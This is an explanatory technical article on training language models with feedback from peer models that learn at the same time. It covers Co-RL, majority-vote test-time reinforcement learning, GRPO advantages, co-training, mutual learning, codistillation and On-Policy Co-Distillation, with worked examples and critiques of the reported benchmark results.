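# Training language models on feedback from other models that are learning at the same time

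## What changes when the source of feedback is also learning

A language model usually learns from a fixed source, such as a reference text, an answer key, a suite of tests, or a scoring model whose weights no longer change. Peer-feedback training replaces some or all of these sources with other models learning in the same run. The models that train together are called a cohort. Much of the interest in this approach comes from problems for which nobody has supplied answers.

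Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, trained pairs of small open models, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems without the answers. In a training step, each model writes 12 responses to the same problem, and a program extracts and counts the final answers. Each model's most common answer becomes the answer key for the other. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. The weights change only after the counting is done, separately for each model, and the two models never share parameters or gradients.

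When models learn from each other, each update to one model can change the feedback the others receive on the next batch. If an update makes Llama more likely to answer 15 to a problem where it used to answer 12, the answer Qwen is graded against can change, even though the correct answer hasn't. Peer feedback is any training signal from another model whose weights are changing in the same run. The task signal is any signal from outside the group, such as a known answer or a unit test. Co-RL has no task signal. Other methods combine the two, and the peer weight, λ, sets how much the peer feedback counts.

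Yang and colleagues compared a teacher that was learning with one that wasn't. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewards from a 3B model that served only as a teacher, the 7B model's average score over seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science rose from 50.4% to 55.8%. When the 3B model also learned, using rewards from the 7B model, the 7B model reached 57.4%. A difference of 1.6 points for one pair of models is weak evidence. The 3B model's own score rose from 42.1% to 47.8% during the joint run, so it was probably a better teacher by the end, which may explain the difference. Unlike an answer key, a teacher that is learning can also get worse.

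### Losses, rewards and the GRPO update

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning lower the model's average loss, where the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05.

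Reinforcement learning needs no reference text. The model, called a policy because it assigns probabilities to possible responses, writes its own complete responses, called rollouts. Something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that this is similar to supervised training. In both cases, the update changes each token's log-probability by an amount that depends on a coefficient, which is always 1 in supervised training but depends on the reward in reinforcement learning and can be negative there.

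The score can come from a verifier, a program or answer key that checks a response without using a learning model. For questions with a known answer, the reward is usually 1 if the response is equivalent to that answer and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). For code, the verifier can run tests. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to predict how good a response is. In the standard recipe, they then freeze the reward model and use its scores to train the language model (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2024).

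Much of the work on peer feedback changes where the score comes from and leaves the rest of the update alone. That update is often GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops this network and compares responses to the same prompt with one another. If the policy writes n responses with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the group-relative advantage of response i is

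Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

and every token in the response gets that advantage as its coefficient. Suppose a model answers a problem four times, giving 12, 15, 15 and 9, and the correct answer is 12. What the model learns depends on who supplies the key:

| Source of the key | Key | Rewards for 12, 15, 15, 9 | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 12 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
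| The model's own majority vote | 15 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| A peer that mostly answers 12 | 12 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| A peer that mostly answers 20 | 20 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With the verifier, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. When the model's own vote is the answer key, the model becomes more likely to repeat the wrong answer and less likely to give the right one. A peer that mostly answers 12 corrects this as well as the verifier does. A peer that mostly answers 20 neither helps nor hurts on this problem, because all four rewards are equal and the advantages are therefore zero. In practice, GRPO adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

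Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all responses score alike, because the deviation is then small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among the biases of GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. If exactly one matches the key, its advantage is 7.9. This is useful when the key is right and the match is a rare success, but if the key is a peer's mistake, the large advantage reinforces that mistake.

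GRPO also limits how far the policy can move. It clips the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities, so moving the ratio beyond a narrow band brings no further gain in the objective. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier model, the reference. If q is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the penalty for that token is q − log q − 1. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and 0.19 when the policy's is double the reference's. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied the penalty by 0.04 before subtracting it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty and relies on a rule-based verifier. Omitting it matters more in a cohort with no task signal, where the penalty may be the only part of the objective tied to anything that stays fixed.

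### Majority voting and its blind spots

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on its own majority vote, and is the usual baseline for peer training. It is a form of self-rewarding training, in which a model's reward comes only from its own outputs or judgments. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the questions of each benchmark, without the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. The program then keeps 32 of the responses, gives a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest, and runs a GRPO update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

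This works even though the vote was right only 37% of the time at the start of the AIME run. Zuo and colleagues point out that the rewards were still right 92% of the time. The untrained model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. So even when the vote was wrong, most wrong responses differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because on a question with a wrong pseudo-label, only responses that share the mistake get a positive advantage. Any correct response gets pushed down along with the other wrong ones. The method gains on questions where the model already gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. The results by difficulty fit this. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5B model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy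 rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and so takes a larger share of the next vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, and that voting discards every minority response regardless of its quality. Long runs of self-rewarding training can also collapse. As of November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no formal framework for telling when majority-vote labels are reliable.

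This matters mainly because answer keys are scarce. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the scarcity. Human evaluation gets more expensive as a model's reasoning gets longer, and on tasks at or beyond expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Labels therefore run out on the hardest problems, where further progress would have to come from. A model can always generate its own feedback on these problems, but that feedback has the same blind spots as the model. A second model might be right where the first is wrong, but it might also make the same mistakes on the same problems (researchers call this error correlation), and then its vote adds nothing to the first model's own.

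### Co-training, the 1998 ancestor

The idea of two learners correcting each other is older than language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to pick out course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, starting with labels for only 12 pages. One classifier used the words on a page, and the other used only the words in links that pointed to it. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled the one page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. These newly labeled pages joined the training set for both classifiers.

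Over five random splits of the data, the error rate of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words.

Blum and Mitchell also proved that a weak first guess and enough unlabelled examples are sufficient to learn an accurate classifier when the two views are independent given the true label. This means that once the label is known, the words on the page carry no further information about the words in the links. One classifier's mistakes then act like random noise in the other's training data, and a learning algorithm that tolerates random noise can average them out. If the two views are always identical, unlabelled examples may add nothing. Blum and Mitchell conceded that full independence was not really plausible for web pages.

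Language models start further from that condition. Two models that read the same prompt have the same view of it, so any independence between them has to come from differences in their weights and training data. In one version of Co-RL, Yang and colleagues partly restore the original design by training one of the two models on reworded problems. The original co-training set also kept its 12 true labels throughout, whereas Co-RL has none.

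### What counts as peer training

A method belongs to this family if it trains at least two models with separate weights in the same run and a training signal passes between them. Several well-known arrangements look similar but don't meet all of these conditions.

Even a very good frozen judge fails because it never changes, and the 3B model that only taught in the Co-RL comparison fails for the same reason. Yuan and colleagues avoided using a frozen judge by having one model, Llama 2 70B, write responses, grade them out of 5 and train on the results. After one round of this training, the judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs of responses rose from 78.7% to 80.4%. But the same weights wrote and judged the responses, so this is self-rewarding training.

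A single model playing several roles can be mistaken for a group of models learning together. *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents. A Challenger writes problems, a Planner outlines a solution, a Solver answers, and a Critic grades the problems and the plans. All four are the same language model under different instructions, and each update changes the weights they share. A misconception about probability in those weights, for example, would affect both the Planner and the Critic. SAGE guards against this with an external verifier, which decides whether an answer is correct and supplies 60% of the Solver's reward. The Critic's grade for the plan supplies at most 20%, and correct formatting the remaining 20%.

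Debate at answering time doesn't count as this kind of training either. Models that read and criticise one another's drafts may well produce a better answer, but their weights stay the same for the next question.

*DeepSeekMath* contains a borderline case. Its iterative version of GRPO repeatedly retrains the reward model on new responses from the policy, mixed with 10% older data. This technically meets the test, because there are two sets of weights, both change, and one provides scores to the other. But the policy supplies only the responses. The reward model's training labels come from rule-based checks of the answers, so its training continues to rely on evidence from outside the two models.

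Zong, Liu and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026). They define co-evolution as at least two units that each change and keep affecting how the others change. They treat an agent as a model plus things like its memory, tools and prompts, so an agent evolves if any of these changes, and two agents can share one model. That definition suits a survey of agents, but it includes systems like SAGE, and a second model has little chance of avoiding the first one's mistakes unless it has separate weights.

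The signals differ a good deal within the narrower family. Zong and colleagues cover three of the examples below: WaltzRL, which trains a critic alongside a conversational model; CoMAS, which turns discussions between models into rewards; and MARS², which has several models search for programs together.

| Signal | What a model receives from its peer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | The probabilities the peer gives to each possible output | Networks that train side by side and learn partly to match each other's probabilities |
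| Comments | Written criticism of a draft | WaltzRL, where the critic earns a reward only if its suggestions improve the next response |
| Votes | The peer's most common answer, which serves as the key | Co-RL |
| Scores | A grade from a peer acting as judge | CoMAS, where one of the agents grades the discussion |
| Rivalry | A reward for beating the peer | An attacker that writes prompts to draw out harmful answers, and a defender that learns to refuse |
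| Shared solutions | The peer's attempts, as material to build on | MARS², where test results spread rewards across a shared tree of programs |

These signals depend on the peers to very different degrees. In MARS², tests still determine whether a program works, and a bad attempt from a peer mostly wastes time. In Co-RL, the peer's vote is the whole reward, so the other model trains directly on the peer's confident mistakes.

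## Learning from a peer's predictions and written comments

A peer's vote gives one bit of information about each response, namely whether the final answer matched. A peer's predictions contain far more, because they include a probability for every possible token at every position. Distillation is training on another model's predictions. Developers usually train a large teacher first, freeze it, and then train a smaller student to imitate it. Distillation becomes peer training when the teacher is still learning too. An early version used image classifiers, with every network acting as both teacher and student.

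### Deep mutual learning

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, trained small groups of networks together, usually from scratch and with no finished teacher. Each network's loss has two terms. One is the ordinary loss on the correct label. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions and its peer's, the same measure of distance that GRPO's KL penalty uses. For a network with predictions p₁ and a peer with predictions p₂, the loss is

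L₁ = −log p₁(correct label) + Σ p₂ log(p₂ / p₁)

where the sum runs over all the possible labels. The peer's loss is the same with p₁ and p₂ swapped. The peer weight λ doesn't appear in the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

The formula also works for a language model, with next words in place of labels. Suppose the training text reads "The cat slept on the sofa" and only three words are possible in the last position. Two models that have read the text up to that position both give "sofa" a probability of 0.6, so both have an ordinary loss of 0.51, but they disagree about the other two words. The divergence is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) = 0.22, so model 1's total loss is 0.73. The table shows how one update would change model 1's scores for the three words (the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities), before multiplying by the learning rate.

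| | sofa | chair | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's probabilities | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model 2's probabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change due to the text | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Change due to the peer | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total change | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

Training on the text alone lowers the scores of "chair" and "moon", because neither was the next word. The peer's predictions show that "chair" was a reasonable guess and "moon" wasn't, so training on both the text and the predictions raises the score of "chair".

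If model 2 never changed, model 1's loss would be lowest when its probabilities were halfway between the text's and model 2's, at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. But model 2 is also moving towards a point halfway between the text and model 1. Both models can stop changing only when each gives "sofa" a probability of 1, so the text still determines what they learn. Without the text, each model's loss would be zero whenever the two agreed, even if both gave "moon" a probability of 0.9.

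Two untrained networks can help each other even though neither has learned anything at the start. Zhang and colleagues argue that all the networks soon learn the correct labels for the training examples, but because they start from different random weights, they differ in which wrong labels they rate as most likely. Training the networks to match each other's predictions pools these estimates. The predictions of a network trained this way were much more spread out, with an average entropy of 1.71, against 0.26 for the same network trained alone. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the training loss of a mutually trained network also rose much less than that of a network trained alone. Networks with this kind of robustness tend to do better on new data.

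One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. They found that a network learned less from the average of its peers' predictions than from each peer separately, and they said this was because averaging made the target too sharply peaked. But their formulas give the same gradient for both methods, and the average of several predictions can't have lower entropy than the individual predictions have on average. The difference they measured probably came from an implementation detail.

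The gains were consistent. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-32 network scored 69.0% when trained alone, while two trained together scored 71.2% and 70.8%. Large networks also gained from training with small ones. A network with 36.5 million parameters went from 78.7% to 80.3% when trained alongside one with 3.3 million, and the small one went from 73.7% to 77.4%.

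Zhang and colleagues also reported that ResNet-32 learned better from a peer than from a frozen teacher. It reached 69.5% accuracy with the 36.5-million-parameter network as a frozen teacher and 70.7% with the same network as a peer. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*, repeated the experiment and traced the difference to overfitting. A teacher that has memorised the training set gives nearly all its probability to the correct label, so its predictions add almost nothing to the label. When they froze the teacher at a different checkpoint, the student reached 70.7% with ordinary distillation, which showed that a frozen teacher with informative predictions could help as much as a peer.

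### Codistillation

Anil and colleagues developed their version, codistillation, to speed up training. Standard parallel training splits each batch of data among many GPUs and averages the gradients. For their language model, using more than 128 GPUs this way didn't help, because with 256 the model needed just as many steps and each step took longer. So they used the other 128 GPUs to train a second copy of the model on different text, and each copy learned partly from the other's predictions.

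The two copies train separately at first because early predictions are of little use as targets and may even do harm. Training apart also keeps the copies different for longer. Each copy then adds the peer term to its loss. Every 50 steps, the two groups of GPUs exchange saved weights, and each group computes its peer's predictions from the saved version until the next exchange. Exchanging every 100 or 250 steps instead made learning only slightly worse. Old predictions do little harm because an output has the same meaning in both models (the probability of a particular token), whereas weights in the same position may have unrelated functions.

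The language model was a recurrent network, the standard design before transformers, trained on English web pages. The codistilled pair reached the baseline's best error in half as many steps and then went lower, although it used twice as many GPUs. Distilling in two stages took 27,000 steps, with 18,000 to train two models and 9,000 to train a third on their combined predictions. Codistillation reached about the same error after 10,000 steps. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Anil and colleagues switched on the peer loss after 3,000 steps. The baseline took 7,250 steps to reach 75% accuracy, while the codistilled model took 5,250 and had reached 75.6% by step 7,250.

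They also tested where the gains came from. A target that isn't fully confident can help a model whatever it contains, so they replaced the peer's predictions with a uniform distribution, and then with the overall frequencies of the words. Codistillation beat both. When both copies trained on the same text, they did only slightly better than the baseline, while copies trained on different text did much better. So each copy's predictions were useful mainly as a summary of text the other hadn't seen, much as the words in a link gave Blum and Mitchell's page classifier evidence that was missing from the page.

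Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*, tested whether these results hold under more ordinary conditions, with smaller batches and several passes through the data. Two codistilled models matched a single model trained in the standard way on the same total number of GPUs, reaching 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet while sending up to 1,000 times less data between servers. They sent less data because they exchanged predictions, which take up 32,000 bits per image, instead of the image network's weights, which take up 800 million bits.

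Matching a peer limits overfitting, as do standard techniques such as a penalty on large weights. In the same experiments, models trained with both at full strength underfitted, so Sodhani and colleagues had to reduce the weight penalty to zero over the course of the run. Four models did no better than two on ImageNet, though they did somewhat better on a small translation dataset.

To find out when more models do help, they divided the features from the first part of a trained image network into eight sets and gave each new model only one set. Accuracy rose steadily from two models to four to eight. When the models could change that first part during training, accuracy barely improved beyond four models. When all the models started from random weights with the same set of features, eight did worse than four. Another peer is useful if it has evidence that the others lack, but training models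 to match each other's predictions tends to reduce that difference.

Some of the difference between peers can come from the order in which they write. *Improving Tree-Structured Decoder Training for Code Generation via Mutual Learning* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2021) paired two models that generate a program as a tree of parts. One finishes each branch before starting the next, and the other works across the tree level by level, so they predict the same piece from different parts of the program. On a dataset of Python code, the branch-by-branch model produced exactly the right program 77.3% of the time when trained alone, 79.0% with a peer of its own kind and 79.6% with a peer of the other kind. On a set of flight-database questions, the figures were 87.7%, 87.8% and 89.3%. The two models weren't fully separate, because they shared the component that reads the instructions. Xie and colleagues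 chose λ separately for each dataset, and the best values ranged from 0.25 to 0.75.

### Matching predictions in current language models

Codistillation has since been used to train very large language models, at least in one direction. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes codistilling Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, from Llama 4 Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion and was still in training when Maverick was released. Computing the predictions of a model that large takes a lot of compute, and codistilling during pretraining spread out that computation for most of the data. The loss changed the balance between Behemoth's predictions and the actual next tokens during training. Meta reported substantial improvements in quality but gave no figures, and it described no signal going back from Maverick to Behemoth.

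The two-way form exists at a smaller scale. *Simplifying Knowledge Transfer in Pretrained Models* (2025) applies it to pairs of pretrained models, on the grounds that even a weak model may have learned something about the data that a stronger one missed. In *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined it with reinforcement learning. They started with two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles text and images, and trained one on text problems and the other on image problems.

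Training alternates between two phases. In one, each copy runs GRPO on its own kind of problem, with a reward for verified answers. In the other, each copy continues this training and also writes responses to the other copy's problems. The advantage for each token in these responses is the other copy's log-probability for the token minus the writer's, multiplied by a constant. If the writer gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the other copy gives it 0.4, the difference is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. At the end, Gu and colleagues merge the weights of the two copies into a single model.

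| Training method | Image average | Text average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.00 | 55.78 | 54.74 |
| One model on both kinds of problem | 55.69 | 55.48 | 55.60 |
| Frozen image expert teaches the text model | 55.99 | 56.23 | 56.09 |
| Frozen text expert teaches the image model | 56.44 | 56.09 | 56.29 |
| Two-way, merged | 56.97 | 58.76 | 57.71 |

Teaching in both directions helped. Without the image copy's teaching, the text average fell to 57.41, and without the text copy's teaching, the image average fell to 56.48. Some of the advantage over frozen teachers came from merging the two copies. Before the merge, they scored 57.24 and 56.94 overall, still about 0.7 to 1 point above the better frozen-teacher run.

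Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to the similarity between teacher and student. They measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens each of several students shared with a frozen image expert. Students with more overlap gained more from distillation, with a correlation of 0.89. Experts that train separately become less similar, so by the time distillation starts, they can't pass on much of what they have learned. Identical models, however, would have nothing to learn from each other. Alternating the phases kept the overlap above 90% while each copy kept learning new things. But the frozen experts had trained to convergence before they began to teach, and Anil and colleagues had already shown how much the choice of checkpoint matters. An expert frozen earlier might have closed part of the gap.

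Matching predictions token by token also requires models that divide text into the same tokens, and models from different developers usually don't. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) approximated a match by adding up one model's log-probabilities over each word and spreading the total evenly across the other model's tokens for that word. They compared three things that models could share during joint training: all their responses, which relied on these approximate probabilities; statistics about their rewards; and verified correct solutions, which a model received only for problems that it failed and a peer solved. Sharing correct solutions gave the best balance between stable training and learning something new. Solutions and written comments are both plain text, so any model can read them.

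### On-Policy Co-Distillation

A comment can also point to the step where a response went wrong. In *Be My Tutor* (June 2026), Byeon, Jeon and colleagues introduced On-Policy Co-Distillation (OPCoD), which trains two models on each other's comments. "On-policy" means that each model learns from responses it wrote itself. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-8B, one each on chemistry, physics and materials science, and then trained them in pairs on multiple-choice questions from both models' subjects.

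The method builds on self-distillation, in which a copy of the model reads something helpful that the model itself doesn't get, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions. One round goes as follows:

1. Both students answer a small set of validation problems, and their scores determine which of them may comment during the round.
2. One student writes eight responses to each training problem. An answer key marks them, and the program keeps the first correct one, if there is one.
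3. The other student acts as tutor, with its weights frozen for the time being, and writes a short comment on each response.
4. A slowly updated copy of the first student reads the problem, the correct response and the comment. It then assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the response that the student already wrote.
5. The student, which has only the problem in front of it, shifts its own probabilities towards the copy's.
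6. After a set number of these updates, the two students swap roles.

A tutor's comment affects training only by changing what the student's own copy predicts. The student therefore learns to reason as it would have if it had read the comment, not to reproduce the tutor's words. The tutor gets no reward for a useful comment, so any improvement in its tutoring is a by-product of its own learning.

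In one of Byeon and colleagues' examples, the physics student got a question about heat capacity wrong because it counted a molecule's vibrations in the same way as its movement and rotation. The chemistry student commented that the contribution from vibration should be separated from the measured total. With this comment in its prompt, the physics student subtracted the other two contributions and got the right answer. The comment helped the physics student even though physics was its stronger subject.

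#### When a tutor must stay silent

Some comments do damage. In another example, a student had correctly ruled out an answer, and a comment from a weak tutor persuaded it to choose that kind of answer after all. Byeon and colleagues therefore silence unreliable tutors for a whole round at a time. For each subject, they calculate how far a student falls short of the better of the two scores, as a fraction of that score, and then add up the fractions:

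gap = Σ (best score − student's score) / best score

A student may comment only if its gap is 0.2 or less. Suppose one student scores 100 in chemistry and 70 in physics, and the other scores 70 and 100. Each has a gap of 0 + 30/100 = 0.3, so neither may comment, and each learns only from its own correct responses. This keeps each student from commenting on problems in the subject where the other is much stronger, but it also keeps each from commenting in the subject where it excels and the other is weak.

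Byeon and colleagues tested whether the rule works better than simply letting each tutor comment on its stronger subject. Students answered questions, read a tutor's comments and answered again, and the researchers counted how often a correct answer became wrong. This happened 2.77% of the time with tutors that passed the rule and 6.53% with tutors that failed it. Even within the tutor's stronger subject, the rates were 3.56% and 5.12%. Some answers would change on a second attempt without any comment, so the difference between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves. The harm was greatest on the hardest problems, where the student had got only one of its eight responses right. On these, 13.79% of correct answers became wrong with passing tutors and 21.88% with failing tutors.

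Full training runs on the physics and chemistry pair gave similar results. With no comments, or with comments only on the tutor's better subject, the physics student ended up worse at physics than when it started. With comments from everyone, both students improved in both subjects even without the rule, and they improved more with it.

The rule can also make the tutoring one-sided. Applied to the students' starting test scores, it would stop the materials student (a gap of 0.33) and the physics student (0.34) from commenting when either is paired with the chemistry student. The actual rule uses validation scores, which may differ somewhat. But these two pairs trained for only two rounds, so the comments may have gone only one way for about half of their training.

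#### Filtering out irrelevant comments

When simply asked for feedback, tutors sometimes commented on a different problem. One tutor, given a question about a damped oscillator, discussed the density and ionisation potential of materials. Under the final prompt, the tutor must first copy one technical term from the question, then write three to five sentences of criticism without giving away the answer. A program discards the comment if the term is missing, too generic, or absent from the question. It also deletes phrases that reveal the answer, because the student's copy could otherwise just repeat the answer.

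About 73% of comments passed the filter at the start of training and 75% at the end. Only about 2.5% failed because the term didn't appear in the question, and most of the other rejected comments had no term or one that was too generic. The filter checks only the topic, so a comment that names the right concept but misunderstands it still passes.

#### Results for the three pairs

Byeon and colleagues compared OPCoD with GRPO and with self-distillation, each applied to a single student on the same questions. Each cell in the table gives the student's accuracy in the two subjects, in the order listed in the first column.

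| Pair | Student's stronger subject | Start | GRPO alone | Self-distillation alone | OPCoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, physics | Materials | 65.1, 48.1 | 67.8, 53.8 | 62.2, 52.3 | 70.5, 55.3 |
| Materials, physics | Physics | 56.0, 51.6 | 66.0, 53.9 | 58.8, 51.9 | 66.1, 54.3 |
| Chemistry, materials | Chemistry | 56.3, 56.1 | 62.0, 65.6 | 70.9, 65.8 | 71.3, 69.8 |
| Chemistry, materials | Materials | 37.6, 65.1 | 57.3, 65.2 | 55.4, 60.0 | 57.5, 66.4 |
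| Physics, chemistry | Physics | 51.6, 37.3 | 52.6, 55.4 | 51.1, 56.7 | 54.1, 58.9 |
| Physics, chemistry | Chemistry | 48.6, 56.3 | 54.3, 62.8 | 56.4, 69.9 | 58.8, 70.2 |

OPCoD has the highest score in all twelve comparisons. Self-distillation alone made three of the six students worse at their own subject, and the peer's comments prevented this. But GRPO, which uses no peer, also improved every student in both subjects. OPCoD's lead over the better of the two baselines ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 points and is less than half a point in five comparisons. OPCoD took slightly longer to train, averaging 6.66 minutes per step instead of 6.25 on the physics and chemistry pair.

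OPCoD still relies on known answers at several points. The answer key identifies the correct response that the student's copy receives along with the comment. The validation scores used to stop weak tutors from commenting come from only 60 problems with known answers, so chance could put a tutor on the wrong side of the threshold. The original fine-tuning also used explanations that another model, gpt-5-mini, wrote when given the correct answers. The method therefore doesn't show that comments can replace the task signal on problems nobody has solved.

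Self-distillation can work without an answer key, at least when no second learner is involved. *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "peers" to mean a single model's own unchecked solutions. A frozen copy of the starting model is given two of these solutions separately, and the student learns only from the changes in the copy's predictions that go in the same direction for both. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on three years of the AIME competition from 21.4% to 54.4%. Because the copy is frozen, its weights can't pick up new mistakes during training, whereas those of an OPCoD tutor can.

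## Rewards for agreeing with peers' answers

Some methods use only the peers' final answers. Co-RL (August 2026) uses the majority answer of one other model as each model's answer key. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback (RLCCF), in which all the models vote on a single answer key.

### How votes become rewards

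Let C(n, b) be the number of model n's responses that give the answer b. A Co-RL cohort forms a ring in which each model takes its key from the one before it, and the first takes its key from the last:

key for model n = the b with the largest C(n − 1, b)

In RLCCF, every model gets the same key. A model's votes count in proportion to its self-consistency, SC, which is the share of its responses that give its most common answer:

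key for all models = the b with the largest Σ SCₙ × C(n, b)

where the sum runs over the models. The reward has the same form in both methods:

r = 1 if the response's answer equals the key, and 0 otherwise

Each model then runs its own GRPO update on its own responses.

One of Co-RL's training problems asks how many vertical asymptotes the graph of y = 2/(x² + x − 6) has. The denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −3, so the answer is 2. Suppose Qwen and Llama each answer it 12 times, as follows:

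| Model | Answers | Key in TTRL | Key in Co-RL | Key in RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 six times, 2 five times, 0 once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama | 2 eight times, 1 twice, 3 twice | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Co-RL uses the same two keys as TTRL but swaps them, so each model trains on the other's majority vote instead of its own. Qwen now gets the right key, and each of its five correct responses has an advantage of +1.18. Llama gets the wrong key, so its two responses with the answer 1 have an advantage of +2.24 each, and the other ten, including all eight correct ones, have −0.45 each.

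The swap helps even though one of the two keys is still wrong. In Yang and colleagues' simplified setting, an update moves a model towards the key's answer by an amount proportional to the standard deviation of the model's rewards. In TTRL, the wrong key moves Qwen by 0.50, because half of Qwen's responses already match it. In Co-RL, the same key moves Llama by only 0.37, and it would have no effect if Llama had never answered 1. The right key moves its recipient by about the same amount under both methods (0.47 or 0.49). Yang and colleagues also prove that, for problems with two possible answers, swapping keys leads both models to the right answer from more starting points than self-training does.

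RLCCF weights Qwen's votes by 0.5 and Llama's by 0.67. The answer 2 therefore gets 5 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.67 = 7.8, the answer 1 gets 4.3, and both models receive the right key. But as in TTRL, each model's votes help determine its own key, and because the models share that key, an error in it affects the whole cohort.

### Co-RL's benchmark results

Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of models. The smaller pair was Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the larger was Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models went twice through problems from the three hardest of the five levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the main version, Co-RL+, one model in each pair read reworded versions of the problems. For example, a question about the shortest angle bisector of a triangle became one about the shortest path across a triangular park.

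The tests were three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC), three programming benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average percentage over all seven. The fourth column shows the best of four methods, including TTRL, that use only the model's own outputs.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Best self-rewarding method | Co-RL+ | True answers |
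|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ improved the models by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points and beat the best self-rewarding method by 0.8 to 2.0 points. For all four models, it also beat training on the true answers, which is surprising because a peer's vote is sometimes wrong.

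For Qwen2.5-7B, Co-RL+'s lead over training on true answers comes almost entirely from GPQA, where it scored 31.3% against 24.2%. That is a difference of 14 questions out of 198, and random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Training on true answers did better on all three mathematics benchmarks and two of the three programming ones. For the other three models, Co-RL+ was also ahead on mathematics. But Qwen2.5-3B scored higher on GSM8K after training on its own votes (80.4%) than after training on the true answers (76.2%), so peers weren't needed to beat training on true answers on that benchmark.

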